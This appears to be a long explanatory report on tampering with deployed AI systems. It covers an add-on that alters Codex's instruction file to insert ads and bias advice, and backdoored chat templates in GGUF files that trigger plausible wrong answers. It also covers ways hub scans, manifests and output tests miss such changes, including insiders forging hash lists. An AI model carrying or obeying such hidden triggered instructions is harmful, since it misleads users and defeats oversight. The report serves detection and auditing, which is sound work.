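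Drimel warns that the same method could bias an agent's technical advice or leak confidential data. Check Point sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Check Point did not observe Haiou stealing data and has no indication that the gateway is malicious. The concern about biased advice is still reasonable because the instruction file can hold any rule. A slanted recommendation is also much harder to notice than an advertisement in reply to "hello".

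Check Point also tried the bundle in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the model identified a prompt injection and declined to follow it. *Скачали джейлбрейк для Codex* (Antipov, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5. The result may not hold for subtler changes, because the advertisement came with many instructions to break rules, which could have made the injection easier for the model to detect.

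Antipov reports that Haiou's installer checks a signature and a hash before it unpacks anything. Both checks pass, and they confirm that the user gets exactly what the author packaged, including the advertisement.

Users are meant to edit their own instruction file, so OpenAI has no approved copy to compare with an altered one. The user or their employer has to keep an approved copy, record its hash and check the file against that hash after installing any add-on. Duggan, who runs a small security company, advises anyone who installed Haiou or Codex-X to search the file for the gateway's address and to check the agent's folder of skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) for any they didn't add. The bundle includes a tool that restores the old settings, but Duggan had not tested it and recommends checking the file again after using it.

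## Chat templates: instructions shipped in the same file as the weights

Haiou changes an instruction file that users can open and read. A model downloaded from the internet can contain hidden instructions in its chat template, a part of the model file that few people look at.

### From a list of messages to one text

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site, or hub, for sharing openly released models, explains in *Chat templates* that a language model continues a sequence of tokens and has no built-in notion of a conversation. Each time someone calls the model, the chat template therefore turns the list of messages into one marked-up text. For many models, it ends that text with the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

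Two models built from the same base can need different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's. Shipping the template with the model is therefore convenient. GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computers, puts a header, metadata and the weights in a single file. The template is one text field in the metadata.

Developers usually publish their weights at full precision, in files too large for an ordinary computer. Other people compress the weights, which can reduce their size by 50% to 75%, and upload the results to the hub as GGUF files. Someone who runs such a file often gets the template from the redistributor, not the developer.

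### The same weights with a different template

A redistributor can replace the template without changing the weights. So can an employee with upload access to their company's private model repository, a risk that Fogel (2025) raises in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*.

Editing the chat template changes the hash of the whole file, but compressing the weights has already made that file different from anything the developer released. There is no official hash to compare with unless the developer also publishes its own GGUF version.

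Many companies screen users' messages for attacks before passing them to a model. The template runs after this screening and can add text to the system prompt, so the added text is never screened. An operator could see it by logging the template's complete output just before the model reads it. If the template adds text only when a conversation contains a certain trigger word or situation, the log will show the addition only for those conversations.

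### Eighteen models, four engines

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such an addition works. Two of the four authors work for Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product that detects altered templates. The other two work for Fujitsu Research of Europe. The team has released its code and data for others to check.

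The researchers took eighteen openly released models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They left the weights alone and altered each model's template to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a trigger. The instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger. This design separates the effect of the template from any effect of the trigger's wording.

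With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger or the altered template alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points, about what chance would produce with 500 questions. With both, average accuracy fell to 15%, though results varied widely between models. The largest Llama model got one question in 500 right, while a small Qwen model still got 68% right. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the original template correctly answered a priest. With the altered template and the trigger, it answered a medical doctor.

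The team repeated the test with three of the models on four inference engines, which are programs that load and run model files. The results varied by less than 5% on average, which is expected because each engine runs the template in the file.

Defences against planted instructions did little. The researchers tested altered templates in simulated agents, where a model can use tools, with the protections from two standard test suites switched on. One protection lowered the share of runs in which a Mistral model obeyed the hidden instruction from 83% to 36%, but with it on, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. The others had almost no effect on that model.

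The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the better ones released since may be no safer. Fogel and colleagues observed that models that follow instructions well tended to be more affected, although they did not establish causation. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a university team in China, reports a similar pattern in text-sorting tasks, where hidden instructions worked more reliably on three models it classes as closed, including Gemini 2.5, than on six open ones.

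When the trigger is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. An output test that doesn't include the trigger can't detect the change, however many questions it contains, so someone has to read the template to find it.

### Comparing the template with the publisher's original

Unlike the weights, a chat template is ordinary text that a person can read. To check it, an auditor extracts the template from the downloaded file and compares its hash with that of the template the model's developer published. If the hashes differ, a line-by-line comparison shows what was added or removed.

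Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that makes this comparison between two GGUF files. It computes both hashes, shows the lines that differ and scores how similar the two templates are. It also returns a result that an automated release system can use to block a model. The researchers' additions were fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. Someone reading the whole template might miss them, but a comparison shows them as the only new lines.

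The comparison has to use the file that the company will actually run. A Hugging Face repository often holds several GGUF files of the same model, compressed to different degrees. In July 2025, Fogel reported that the site displayed only the template from the first file, so a reviewer could approve that template and then download a file containing a different one.

The engine may not use the template in the file. Some engines supply a default template for simple models, and an operator can tell an engine to load a separate template file. The operator should therefore find out which template the engine has loaded and give it its own entry in the manifest. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a manifest without the template passed an altered system every time, even though 77.5% of the system's outputs had changed.

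Comparing a template with the developer's original also raises false alarms, because people edit templates for good reasons, such as working around a fault in an engine, adding support for tools or including a company's own system prompt. Fogel and colleagues wrote some safety templates that, together with a safety-minded system prompt, raised the share of malicious requests that seven models refused by about 12 percentage points on average. The comparison would flag those templates too. The researchers conclude that false alarms make the method impractical at scale.

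This objection is much weaker for a single company, because a company that runs twenty models has at most twenty sets of differences to read. Once someone has approved a customised template, the company can store its hash, and a hash check will raise no further alarm until the template changes. Suppose the bank ran an openly released model on its own servers and kept its forty approved lines in the template. The first comparison would show all forty, and a member of staff would recognise them. After that, a hash check would catch a forty-first line just as it would in a separate prompt file. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, recommends comparing templates with known good originals before putting a model into service.

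### Scanning for suspicious structure

A hub that receives files from strangers may have no original to compare them with, but it can scan each template for logic that legitimate templates rarely need. A template has to check the role of each message to choose the right markers, but it rarely needs to look for particular wording in the user's message and then add instructions to the system prompt. Fogel and colleagues propose flagging templates that combine these steps, and report that such a scanner would have caught both of the altered files they checked it against. This is a weak test because they had written the files themselves. They also give no false-alarm rate for ordinary templates, and a determined attacker can write a template that evades pattern scans. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence against tampering than a match with the publisher's hash.

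Hugging Face's existing scans check for a different danger. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to the hub, saw no warnings after the scans finished, and then removed the files. Wang and colleagues, who have no connection with Pillar, also found that the hub's scans missed their altered templates.

Security companies began checking templates for dangerous code after a researcher showed in 2024 that a template could run malicious code on the computer that loaded the model. The attack relied on a flaw in llama-cpp-python, whose developers have since fixed it. JFrog's scanner, one of those the hub uses, extracts the template from each GGUF model and analyses it for malicious code, according to JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI*. A test in Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* runs the template in a restricted environment and reports whether a security error occurs. A template that adds an English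 sentence to the prompt causes no such error, because it affects the model's answers without harming the computer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect altered templates by reading them and judging what they were for. They used altered templates for four models, five tasks and two kinds of trigger, and asked about each template five times. GPT-4o called them malicious in 15 of 200 answers (7.5%) and never flagged an unaltered template. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably catch more. Somebody should repeat the test, because an automatic first reading would make reviewing a whole hub much less work.

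### Reading each distinct template once

In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among them, an average of about 575 files per template. Hugging Face could have a person read each distinct template once, record the hashes of the approved templates, and mark every file that contains one as reviewed.

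At fifteen minutes per template, the first pass would take about 780 hours, or roughly twenty weeks of work for one person. After that, only new templates would need reading. Fogel put the number of distinct templates at around 2,600 in January 2026. If the two counts are comparable, about 180 new ones appeared each month. Reading those would take one reviewer about 45 hours a month, which is little work for an organisation that hosts 1.8 million of these files.

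This arrangement also deals with much of the false-alarm problem, because a popular customised template would need only one decision, however many files contain it. Each distinct edit, whether harmless or malicious, would still join the queue, and the hub could show a warning on the file until someone had read the template.

James Hodgkinson of Splunk, a data-analysis company, showed in *Trust at Inference Time* that one person can collect the templates. He surveyed the 156,838 GGUF models that the hub listed in January 2026. His program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the metadata, and took around ten seconds per repository. At that speed, the whole survey would take about 18 days. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. His count of distinct records is less than half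 of Pillar's for the same month, probably because the two surveys defined duplicates differently.

Hodgkinson also compared the template that each repository displayed with the one inside the file. The differences were generally due to style or a different target engine, and he found no sign of tampering. This is the best available evidence that altered templates were not a widespread problem in early 2026, but it doesn't exclude a single altered file aimed at one company. He describes the last narrowing step only as aggregation and comparison, so it is hard to judge whether that step would have kept a rare template.

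After the 2024 flaw became public, Hugging Face checked the chat templates of more than 116,000 GGUF models on its hub for dangerous code, also by downloading only the start of each file. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) reports that the search flagged about 70 models as suspicious, few enough to read by hand. The only dangerous one was a demonstration by the researcher who had found the flaw. A search for hidden instructions would probably flag more models, since legitimate templates contain instructions too, but Hugging Face has already shown that it can collect the text.

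### How the platforms responded

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would keep the report in mind for future versions. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, received their report on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and choosing ones they trust. That was a lot to ask of users because, according to Fogel, LM Studio's search page didn't show templates and the program loaded them without a warning.

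Neither company appears to have announced a change since. On 6 November 2026, Fogel and his co-author Omer Hofman spoke at a conference of OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Their abstract (OWASP, 2026) still describes the template as the one component that none of the hub's scans check. This is too strong, since JFrog examines templates for malicious code, but there is no sign that any of the hub's scans looks for added instructions.

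The new tools come from the researchers. According to the abstract, they include a free scanner that combines pattern rules with a classifier, a small model the team trained on templates from the hub. Fogel and Hofman also proposed changing CycloneDX, a standard format for listing the components of a software product. CycloneDX already has a label that marks a component as a model's chat template. Under the proposal, the template would become a component that its author can sign, and its hash and signature would be distributed with it. A company that downloads a compressed model could then check whether the template is still the one the developer wrote, even if a redistributor had changed the rest of the file.

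## DIB-Bench: output tests compared with file hashes

A company that has approved an AI system needs to know whether the system answering its customers is still the one it approved. It can test the system's answers or compare the system's files with the approved ones. Su and colleagues at the University of Connecticut tried both methods on the same altered systems. They named their benchmark DIB-Bench after "deployment-integrity blindness", their term for what happens when an evaluation passes a system that somebody has changed.

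### One altered part at a time

Each system in DIB-Bench has six parts: a model, a system prompt, a set of tools, a document store with rules for searching it, runtime software and an output filter. The benchmark runs an unaltered version of each system and six altered versions, each with only one part changed.

Every version received 120 tasks of five types: answering questions from a supplied text, deciding whether a policy allowed a request, choosing a tool, refusing to reveal a secret, and answering canary probes, which are questions planted to expose a particular fault. The tasks were synthetic, not taken from real users.

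One of the alterations replaced the model. The researchers tried this with three pairs of models, replacing Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.) They ran all seven versions three times for each pair, with different random seeds. Seven versions, 120 tasks and nine runs make 7,560 scored examples.

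Simple programs scored the outputs by standard rules and again by strict rules, which allowed less leeway for faults such as a wrong format. Qwen3-8B, an openly released language model, and GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, also judged the outputs' quality. The table gives the percentage of outputs each scorer accepted.

| Altered part | What the researchers did | Standard rules | Strict rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
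|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left the system alone | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model | Swapped in another model | 95.2 | 72.4 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt | Added an unauthorized instruction | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tools | Made a restricted tool appear safe | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval | Added overriding text to the documents or search rules | 89.0 | 67.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
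| Runtime software | Changed the record of the software in use | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Output filter | Modified the text after the model had written it | 61.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six alterations | | 88.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

### Judging quality and detecting tampering

Average acceptance of the altered systems rose from 88.6% with standard rules to 94.1% with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The researchers conclude that stronger evaluators miss more tampering, because a more capable judge is better at recognising correct answers and the altered systems still answered most tasks correctly.

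The results for the unaltered system weaken this conclusion. GPT-5-nano accepted almost everything, including 99.7% of the unaltered system's outputs. Detection depends on the gap between the unaltered and altered systems, which was 9.0 percentage points with standard rules, 12.3 with strict rules, 10.6 with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano. Qwen3-8B therefore separated them slightly better than the standard rules did. GPT-5-nano did worst, but it is a small model and the researchers ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. The results show that a judge can be good at scoring answers and still be poor at detecting tampering, but they don't establish that detection gets worse as judges improve.

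The researchers also asked GPT-5-nano to detect tampering directly, by flagging outputs that showed signs of coming from a system that departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the unaltered system's outputs, 52.6% of those produced with the altered prompt and 51.2% of those produced with the altered runtime record. An operator who relied on it would have rejected more than half of the legitimate outputs and could not have used the flags to tell which system was altered.

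The best models now available are far more capable than GPT-5-nano and might do better. But the auditor had to judge each output by itself, and a single output may contain no sign of the change. The bank's customer had the same difficulty. Comparing many answers with a reference set can reveal more. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares the answers a model gives under two system prompts. *You've Changed* (2025) found that an added instruction shifted the average sentiment of 3,000 generated book reviews.

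A company usually sets a pass mark for the whole test. With a pass mark of 80%, five of the six altered systems passed under the standard rules and three passed under the strict rules. When the strict pass mark was raised to 90%, all six failed, but so did the unaltered system, which scored 85.4%. The best setting that still passed the unaltered system caught four of the six altered ones. It used only the canary probes, scored strictly, with a pass mark of 70%.

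### Tests find what they ask about

The altered systems failed mainly on tasks that involved the altered behaviour. With standard rules, the system with the altered output filter passed 44% of the policy tasks and none of the secret-keeping tasks or canary probes. The system with altered tools passed 64% of the tool-choice tasks, and the one with altered retrieval passed 67% of the secret-keeping tasks. These systems scored close to 100% on most other types of task.

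Whether output tests revealed a model swap depended on how much ability the swap removed. When Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced a model more than four times its size, acceptance fell to 85.6% under the standard rules and 38.3% under the strict rules. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance under the standard rules rose from 92.8% to 100%, so the swap would have looked like an improvement to anyone watching only that score.

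Because the 120 tasks were synthetic, the researchers repeated parts of the study on public benchmarks. On a test of calling software functions, the altered systems averaged 99.9% and the unaltered one 100%. On school mathematics problems, the altered systems scored 27.6% and the unaltered one 27.7%. These scores are low, probably in part because the researchers limited each answer to 160 tokens, which is too short for many worked solutions. On 16 simulated banking tasks, the system with the altered prompt completed eight, the unaltered one seven, and the one with the 1.5B model swapped in four. The largest model tested had 20 billion weights, so the study provides little direct evidence about the biggest commercial products.

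Two incidents at Anthropic suggest that the problem extends beyond small models and invented tasks. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, the company added a line to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting the length of its messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users were already complaining about the product for several reasons, and the company investigated by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

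In August and early September 2025, faults in the software that serves Anthropic's models made some answers worse for weeks. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Nobody was trying to hide these faults, but an insider who knows what the company tests could choose a change that the tests don't cover.

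### How many samples a test needs

Su and colleagues also prove a theorem about any test that uses only a system's outputs. Let A be the unaltered system and B the altered one. Let 𝒟 be the distribution of test inputs, meaning how often each input comes up. For an input x, the total variation distance TV(A(x), B(x)) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of answers. It is 0 if the two systems give every answer with the same probability, and 1 if they never give the same answer. The output shift ε is the average of this distance over the test inputs:

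ε = E_{x∼𝒟}[TV(A(x), B(x))]

A test takes N independent samples, each consisting of an input and the answer to it, and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its distinguishing advantage is the difference between its chance of raising an alarm on B and its chance of raising one on A. A useless test has an advantage of 0 and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. The theorem sets a limit that applies to every test:

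|Pr(alarm | B) − Pr(alarm | A)| ≤ Nε

The proof relies on each extra sample adding at most ε to the distance between what the tester would see from A and from B. The limit holds however the tester analyses the samples, so it covers rules, language-model judges and fingerprinting (trying to identify a model from its answers).

The theorem also guarantees that if ε is above zero, some test has a chance of error of no more than δ once

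N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

This test uses a set of input-and-answer pairs that turns up at least ε more often with one system than with the other. The tester counts how often pairs from the set appear in the samples, then chooses the system whose expected frequency is closer. The choice can be wrong only if the observed frequency is off by at least ε/2. The chance of that is at most 2e^(−Nε²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives the formula.

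Suppose the output shift is 5% (ε = 0.05) and the tester accepts a 1% chance of error (δ = 0.01). Then 2/ε² is 800 and ln(200) is about 5.30, and multiplying them gives roughly 4,240 samples. The limit Nε gives a much lower minimum. An error rate of 1% on both systems requires an advantage of 0.98, and 0.98/0.05 is 19.6, so any test needs at least 20 samples.

The range from 20 to 4,240 is wide because the number of samples needed depends on the type of shift as well as its size. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) considers an event that never happens under one hypothesis and happens at rate ε under the other. The number of samples needed to tell the hypotheses apart grows only in proportion to 1/ε. If the altered system gives a bizarre reply 5% of the time and the unaltered one never does, 90 samples are enough for a 99% chance of seeing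 at least one such reply. If the alteration instead makes an ordinary recommendation more frequent, from 50% to 55%, the tester needs about 2,200 samples to keep both types of error at 1%.

For a fixed chance of error, the required number of samples is proportional to 1/h², where h is the Hellinger distance, another measure of distance between distributions. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) gives the general inequality ε² ≤ h² ≤ 2ε, so the required number lies between the order of 1/ε and the order of 1/ε². Grok's remarks about South Africa in answers about baseball were close to the 1/ε extreme, which needs the fewest samples, while a slight tilt in financial advice is close to the 1/ε² extreme, which needs the most.

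The number of questions a test needs depends on which questions it asks. In the bank example, the added line raised the share of investing answers that put the bank's fund first from 30% to 60%. If the testers ask only about investing and count only which fund comes first, ε is 0.30 and the formula gives 118 questions for a 1% chance of error. If one question in 20 is about investing and they score the whole test the same way, the average shift falls to 0.015 and the formula gives about 47,100.

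These figures assume that the tester knows which answers to count and how often the unaltered system gives them. The theorem guarantees that a suitable test exists, but it doesn't help the tester find it. A tester who doesn't know what the insider changed has to try many counts, and some will raise false alarms by chance.

### When the output shift is zero

If ε = 0, then Nε = 0 for every N. Both systems give the same distribution of answers to the test inputs, so even a perfect judge can't tell them apart better than chance, however many samples it sees. The altered system may still behave differently on inputs that the test doesn't include.

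To produce such a case, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt that applied only when the user's message contained a trigger. On ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system always made the same decisions as the unaltered one. On 58 separate tasks that contained the trigger, 81.0% of its outputs were harmful, meaning they broke a policy or revealed a secret. The unaltered system's rate on ordinary tasks was 13.3%.

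The same alteration produced harmful outputs on 48.3% of triggered tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and on all of them with Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models follow hidden instructions more reliably. Fogel and colleagues saw a similar tendency with altered templates. However, three models from two families are weak evidence for a trend. The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model are similar in size, so the difference between their results may have little to do with capability.

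It is also doubtful that ε was zero. Two systems can reach the same decision in different words, so matching decisions don't show that the distributions of answers match. Even a perfect match on 120 tasks is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true mismatch rate of up to about 2.5%. Only Qwen2.5-7B matched perfectly. The study reports that the other two models matched on at least 96.6% of tasks, so each may have differed on as many as four of the 120. The study ran its models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so a tester with a copy of the unaltered system could have compared the two systems' answers task by task. At a mismatch rate of 3.4%, about 135 tasks would give a 99% chance of finding a difference.

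This criticism applies to the experiment but does not affect the theorem. The model reads the system prompt in every conversation, so an instruction there can slightly affect answers even when the trigger is absent. An altered chat template can leave the text the model reads unchanged until the trigger appears, in which case ε is exactly zero on test inputs without the trigger.

### A trigger met once in a million inputs

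Suppose the trigger appears in one input in a million, and the testers draw their inputs from the same mix as real users. The average shift ε is then at most 0.000001. By the theorem, a test with 1,000 samples has an advantage of at most 0.001, which is hardly better than guessing.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many probes such a search takes. If each probe has probability p of containing the trigger, testers need 1/p probes on average to send it once, and about ln(1/η)/p to reduce the chance of missing it to η. A one-in-a-million trigger therefore takes a million probes on average, about 3 million for a 95% chance of sending it and about 4.6 million for 99%. The testers also have to recognise the altered answer when they see it.

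Users would encounter the trigger long before the testers did. A typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would come up about 1,000 times daily.

Jones and colleagues predict rare failures from small tests. They measure each query's probability of producing a given bad output, even when that probability is very low, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the sample. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works because the risk of ordinary failures varies gradually across queries. A trigger doesn't raise the risk for queries that lack it, so extrapolating from those queries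 would probably give no warning.

Testers can also choose each probe based on earlier answers instead of at random. Su and colleagues leave this case to future work. Srivastava proves that it doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggering inputs have no pattern. With m probes, the chance of hitting one is still at most mp. Real triggers may be easier to find, because an insider usually has a purpose. Someone who wanted to slant a bank's advice would choose a trigger that bank customers use, and testers who guess the purpose can concentrate their probes on such inputs.

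### Comparing the files with the approved list

The other method in DIB-Bench checks file hashes instead of asking the system questions. A system passes only if the hash of every listed part matches its entry in the approved manifest.

In the main study, this check rejected every altered system and passed every unaltered one. It also identified the altered part each time. When the researchers changed the system prompt, for example, the prompt's hash differed and the other five matched. The size of ε made no difference, because the check doesn't use the outputs. The check also caught the hidden instruction in the system prompt, which the ordinary tasks had failed to reveal, because adding it changed the prompt's hash.

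This perfect record follows from the study's design. Each alteration changed a part on the manifest, and so changed that part's hash. The result confirms that the check works as intended, but it is not an estimate of how much real tampering a company would catch. Two further experiments are more informative about that.

In one of them, the researchers changed things the manifest didn't list. They raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which changed 33.3% of the outputs, and the system still passed the manifest check every time. The altered chat template described in the previous section passed too. They then moved the triggered instruction from the system prompt into the template. The altered system now passed the manifest check, and its decisions on ordinary tasks matched those of the unaltered system, but 86.2% of its outputs on tasks with the trigger were harmful.

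Adding the template's hash to the manifest closes this gap. Su and colleagues suggest that a company could instead hash the complete text that reaches the model, but that text changes with every user message, so hashing the template is simpler.

In the other experiment, the researchers made harmless changes to listed parts. They reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, and separately installed a minor software update. Every decision stayed the same, yet the manifest check failed both systems. A mismatch therefore shows that a part has changed, so a person still has to find out whether the change matters.

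The harmless changes also show a flaw in how the study scores blindness. It counts an output as blindness whenever the output passes but the manifest check fails, so the reworded prompt scores 100% blindness even though there was no fault for an output test to find. The main results have the same problem. Altering the runtime record barely changed acceptance, at 97.4% against 97.6% with standard rules, and it was reasonable to accept those outputs.

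The two methods work best in sequence, with file hashes first. A hash mismatch shows which part to examine, and a diff shows what somebody added. If the addition mentions a trigger, testers can put it in their questions. At the 81% rate of harmful outputs measured with Qwen2.5-7B, three such questions would have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Without the added text, testers would need about a million questions to find a trigger that occurs in one question in a million.

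Output tests are still necessary because file hashes don't measure quality. Anthropic had approved the line that limited Claude Code's messages, so the instructions would have matched a manifest made at release even though the agent performed worse. The decline showed up only in the wider evaluations.

### What belongs on the list

A check that reads only one part of a system can't detect a change confined to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and concludes that every layer needs its own defence, because an attacker will choose a layer that has none. The value of a manifest therefore depends on how complete it is.

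In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) set out the minimum contents of a component list for AI systems, known as a software bill of materials. The list includes hashes for models and datasets, but not the system prompt or the chat template. A company could therefore follow the guidance and still have no record that would reveal an added line in its prompt. If the template is stored inside the model file, as in GGUF, a hash of the whole file covers it, but a hash of the weights alone does not. The guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

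Agents need a longer list of things to check, because an agent can gain power while its model, code and software inventory appear unchanged. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes how this can happen: someone might connect a tool that can write to a database, widen the agent's login rights or reduce the number of actions that need a person's approval. The paper proposes keeping a versioned record of everything the agent may do, which a release system compares with the previous version before each deployment. If the bank's assistant could place orders as well as recommend funds, an edit to its permissions might do more damage than the forty-first line of its prompt.

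A longer list produces more mismatches to review, and staff who see harmless ones every day may start approving them without reading them. If the bank recorded the new hash whenever it approved an edit, as it could with a customised template, a mismatch would mean somebody had bypassed the approval process.

### When an insider can change the manifest

Su and colleagues assume that the manifest is trustworthy and acknowledge that their study does not cover an attacker who can forge it. This is the study's most serious gap for insider tampering. An employee who can edit the bank's system prompt may also be able to edit the list of approved hashes. An administrator who controls the server could instead alter the program that computes the current hashes, so that it reports the old value while customers get the new prompt.

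Keeping the approved list on a separate system controlled by a different person would stop the employee who has access only to the prompt and the server's copy of the list, but not the administrator, because the false report comes from the server itself. The researchers recommend stating how each hash was obtained, since a company's own declaration is weaker evidence than a signed build record or a measurement backed by the server's hardware.

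## Testing a hosted model from outside

A company that rents a model can't hash the provider's files and can only send questions through an API, an interface for requests from other programs, and study the answers. Suppose the bank suspects that someone at the developer has altered the model it rents or added an instruction above the bank's own forty lines. Researchers have built several tests for a customer in this position, mostly to catch providers that serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Few have tried these tests on an added instruction.

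### Comparing two sets of answers

One changed answer proves little, so a two-sample test compares two sets of answers and estimates whether they could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this method to hosted language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024).

The customer first collects answers from a trusted reference. This can be the customer's own copy if the model is openly released, or the developer's official API if a reseller provides the model. A customer who buys a closed model directly from its developer can use only the service's earlier answers as a reference, and these can't reveal a change made before the customer began collecting them.

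The customer then sends the same questions, with the same settings, to the service under test. Gao and colleagues used 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each side. To measure how similar two answers to the same question are, they counted the positions at which both have the same token. Let S_RR be the average similarity between two reference answers, S_TT the average between two answers from the tested service, and S_RT the average between one of each. The test statistic is

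D = S_RR + S_TT − 2S_RT

If both sets come from the same distribution, D is close to zero. Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 17. D is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6.

To judge whether 6 is large, the customer shuffles the two sets together, splits the answers at random into two new sets and computes D again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The new sets differ only by chance. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a D of at least 6, the p-value is 0.012, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 and counts as an alarm. At that threshold, an unchanged service sets off a false alarm in about 5% of tests.

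### Eleven of 31 services

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by compressing the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the output. With 250 answers, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected the change about three times in four. It also detected further training more than half the time, even when they trained the model on computer code and tested it on encyclopedia text.

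In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) from nine companies selling access to four of Meta's Llama models. They tightened the threshold to 1%, repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats raised an alarm. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers disclosed this connection and released their code.

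The results don't show why the eleven differed. Compressed weights, a fault in the serving software and a hidden instruction can all change a model's answers, and Gao and colleagues did not test the effect of an instruction separately.

### What an added instruction does to these tests

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system message of five small open models, keeping the weights, settings and chat template fixed. The message was a single space, the stock sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They compared each version with the same model without a system message, which made 15 comparisons.

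Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 cases. A second method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), raised an alarm in 8, including all five with the longest prompt. It checks how highly a reference model ranks the text the service produced, and the reference model must reveal its token probabilities. Wang and colleagues also adapted LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that uses a model's replies to eight queries to identify which of 42 known versions it is. The adapted tool raised an alarm in 3 cases. LLMmap's designers chose queries whose answers change little when the model changes only slightly, so it is poorly suited to finding one extra line.

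Wang and colleagues count all these alarms as false because the model was the advertised one, but for a customer looking for a secret instruction, they are correct detections. The rates may be lower for a real insider's edit, because adding one line to a forty-line system message is probably a smaller change than adding a message where there was none, and because the models tested had fewer than two billion weights each.

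Wang and colleagues built a test to detect a swapped model without reacting to changes in its instructions. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records only which tool the model picks. With 1,000 queries, which cost less than a dollar, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It raised an alarm in only one of the 15 cases with a changed system message.

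A customer could run both tests. If only the wording test raised an alarm, that would suggest the provider had changed the instructions or the serving software. If both tests did, a change of model would be more likely. This is only a rough guide, because a long enough instruction can also change tool choices.

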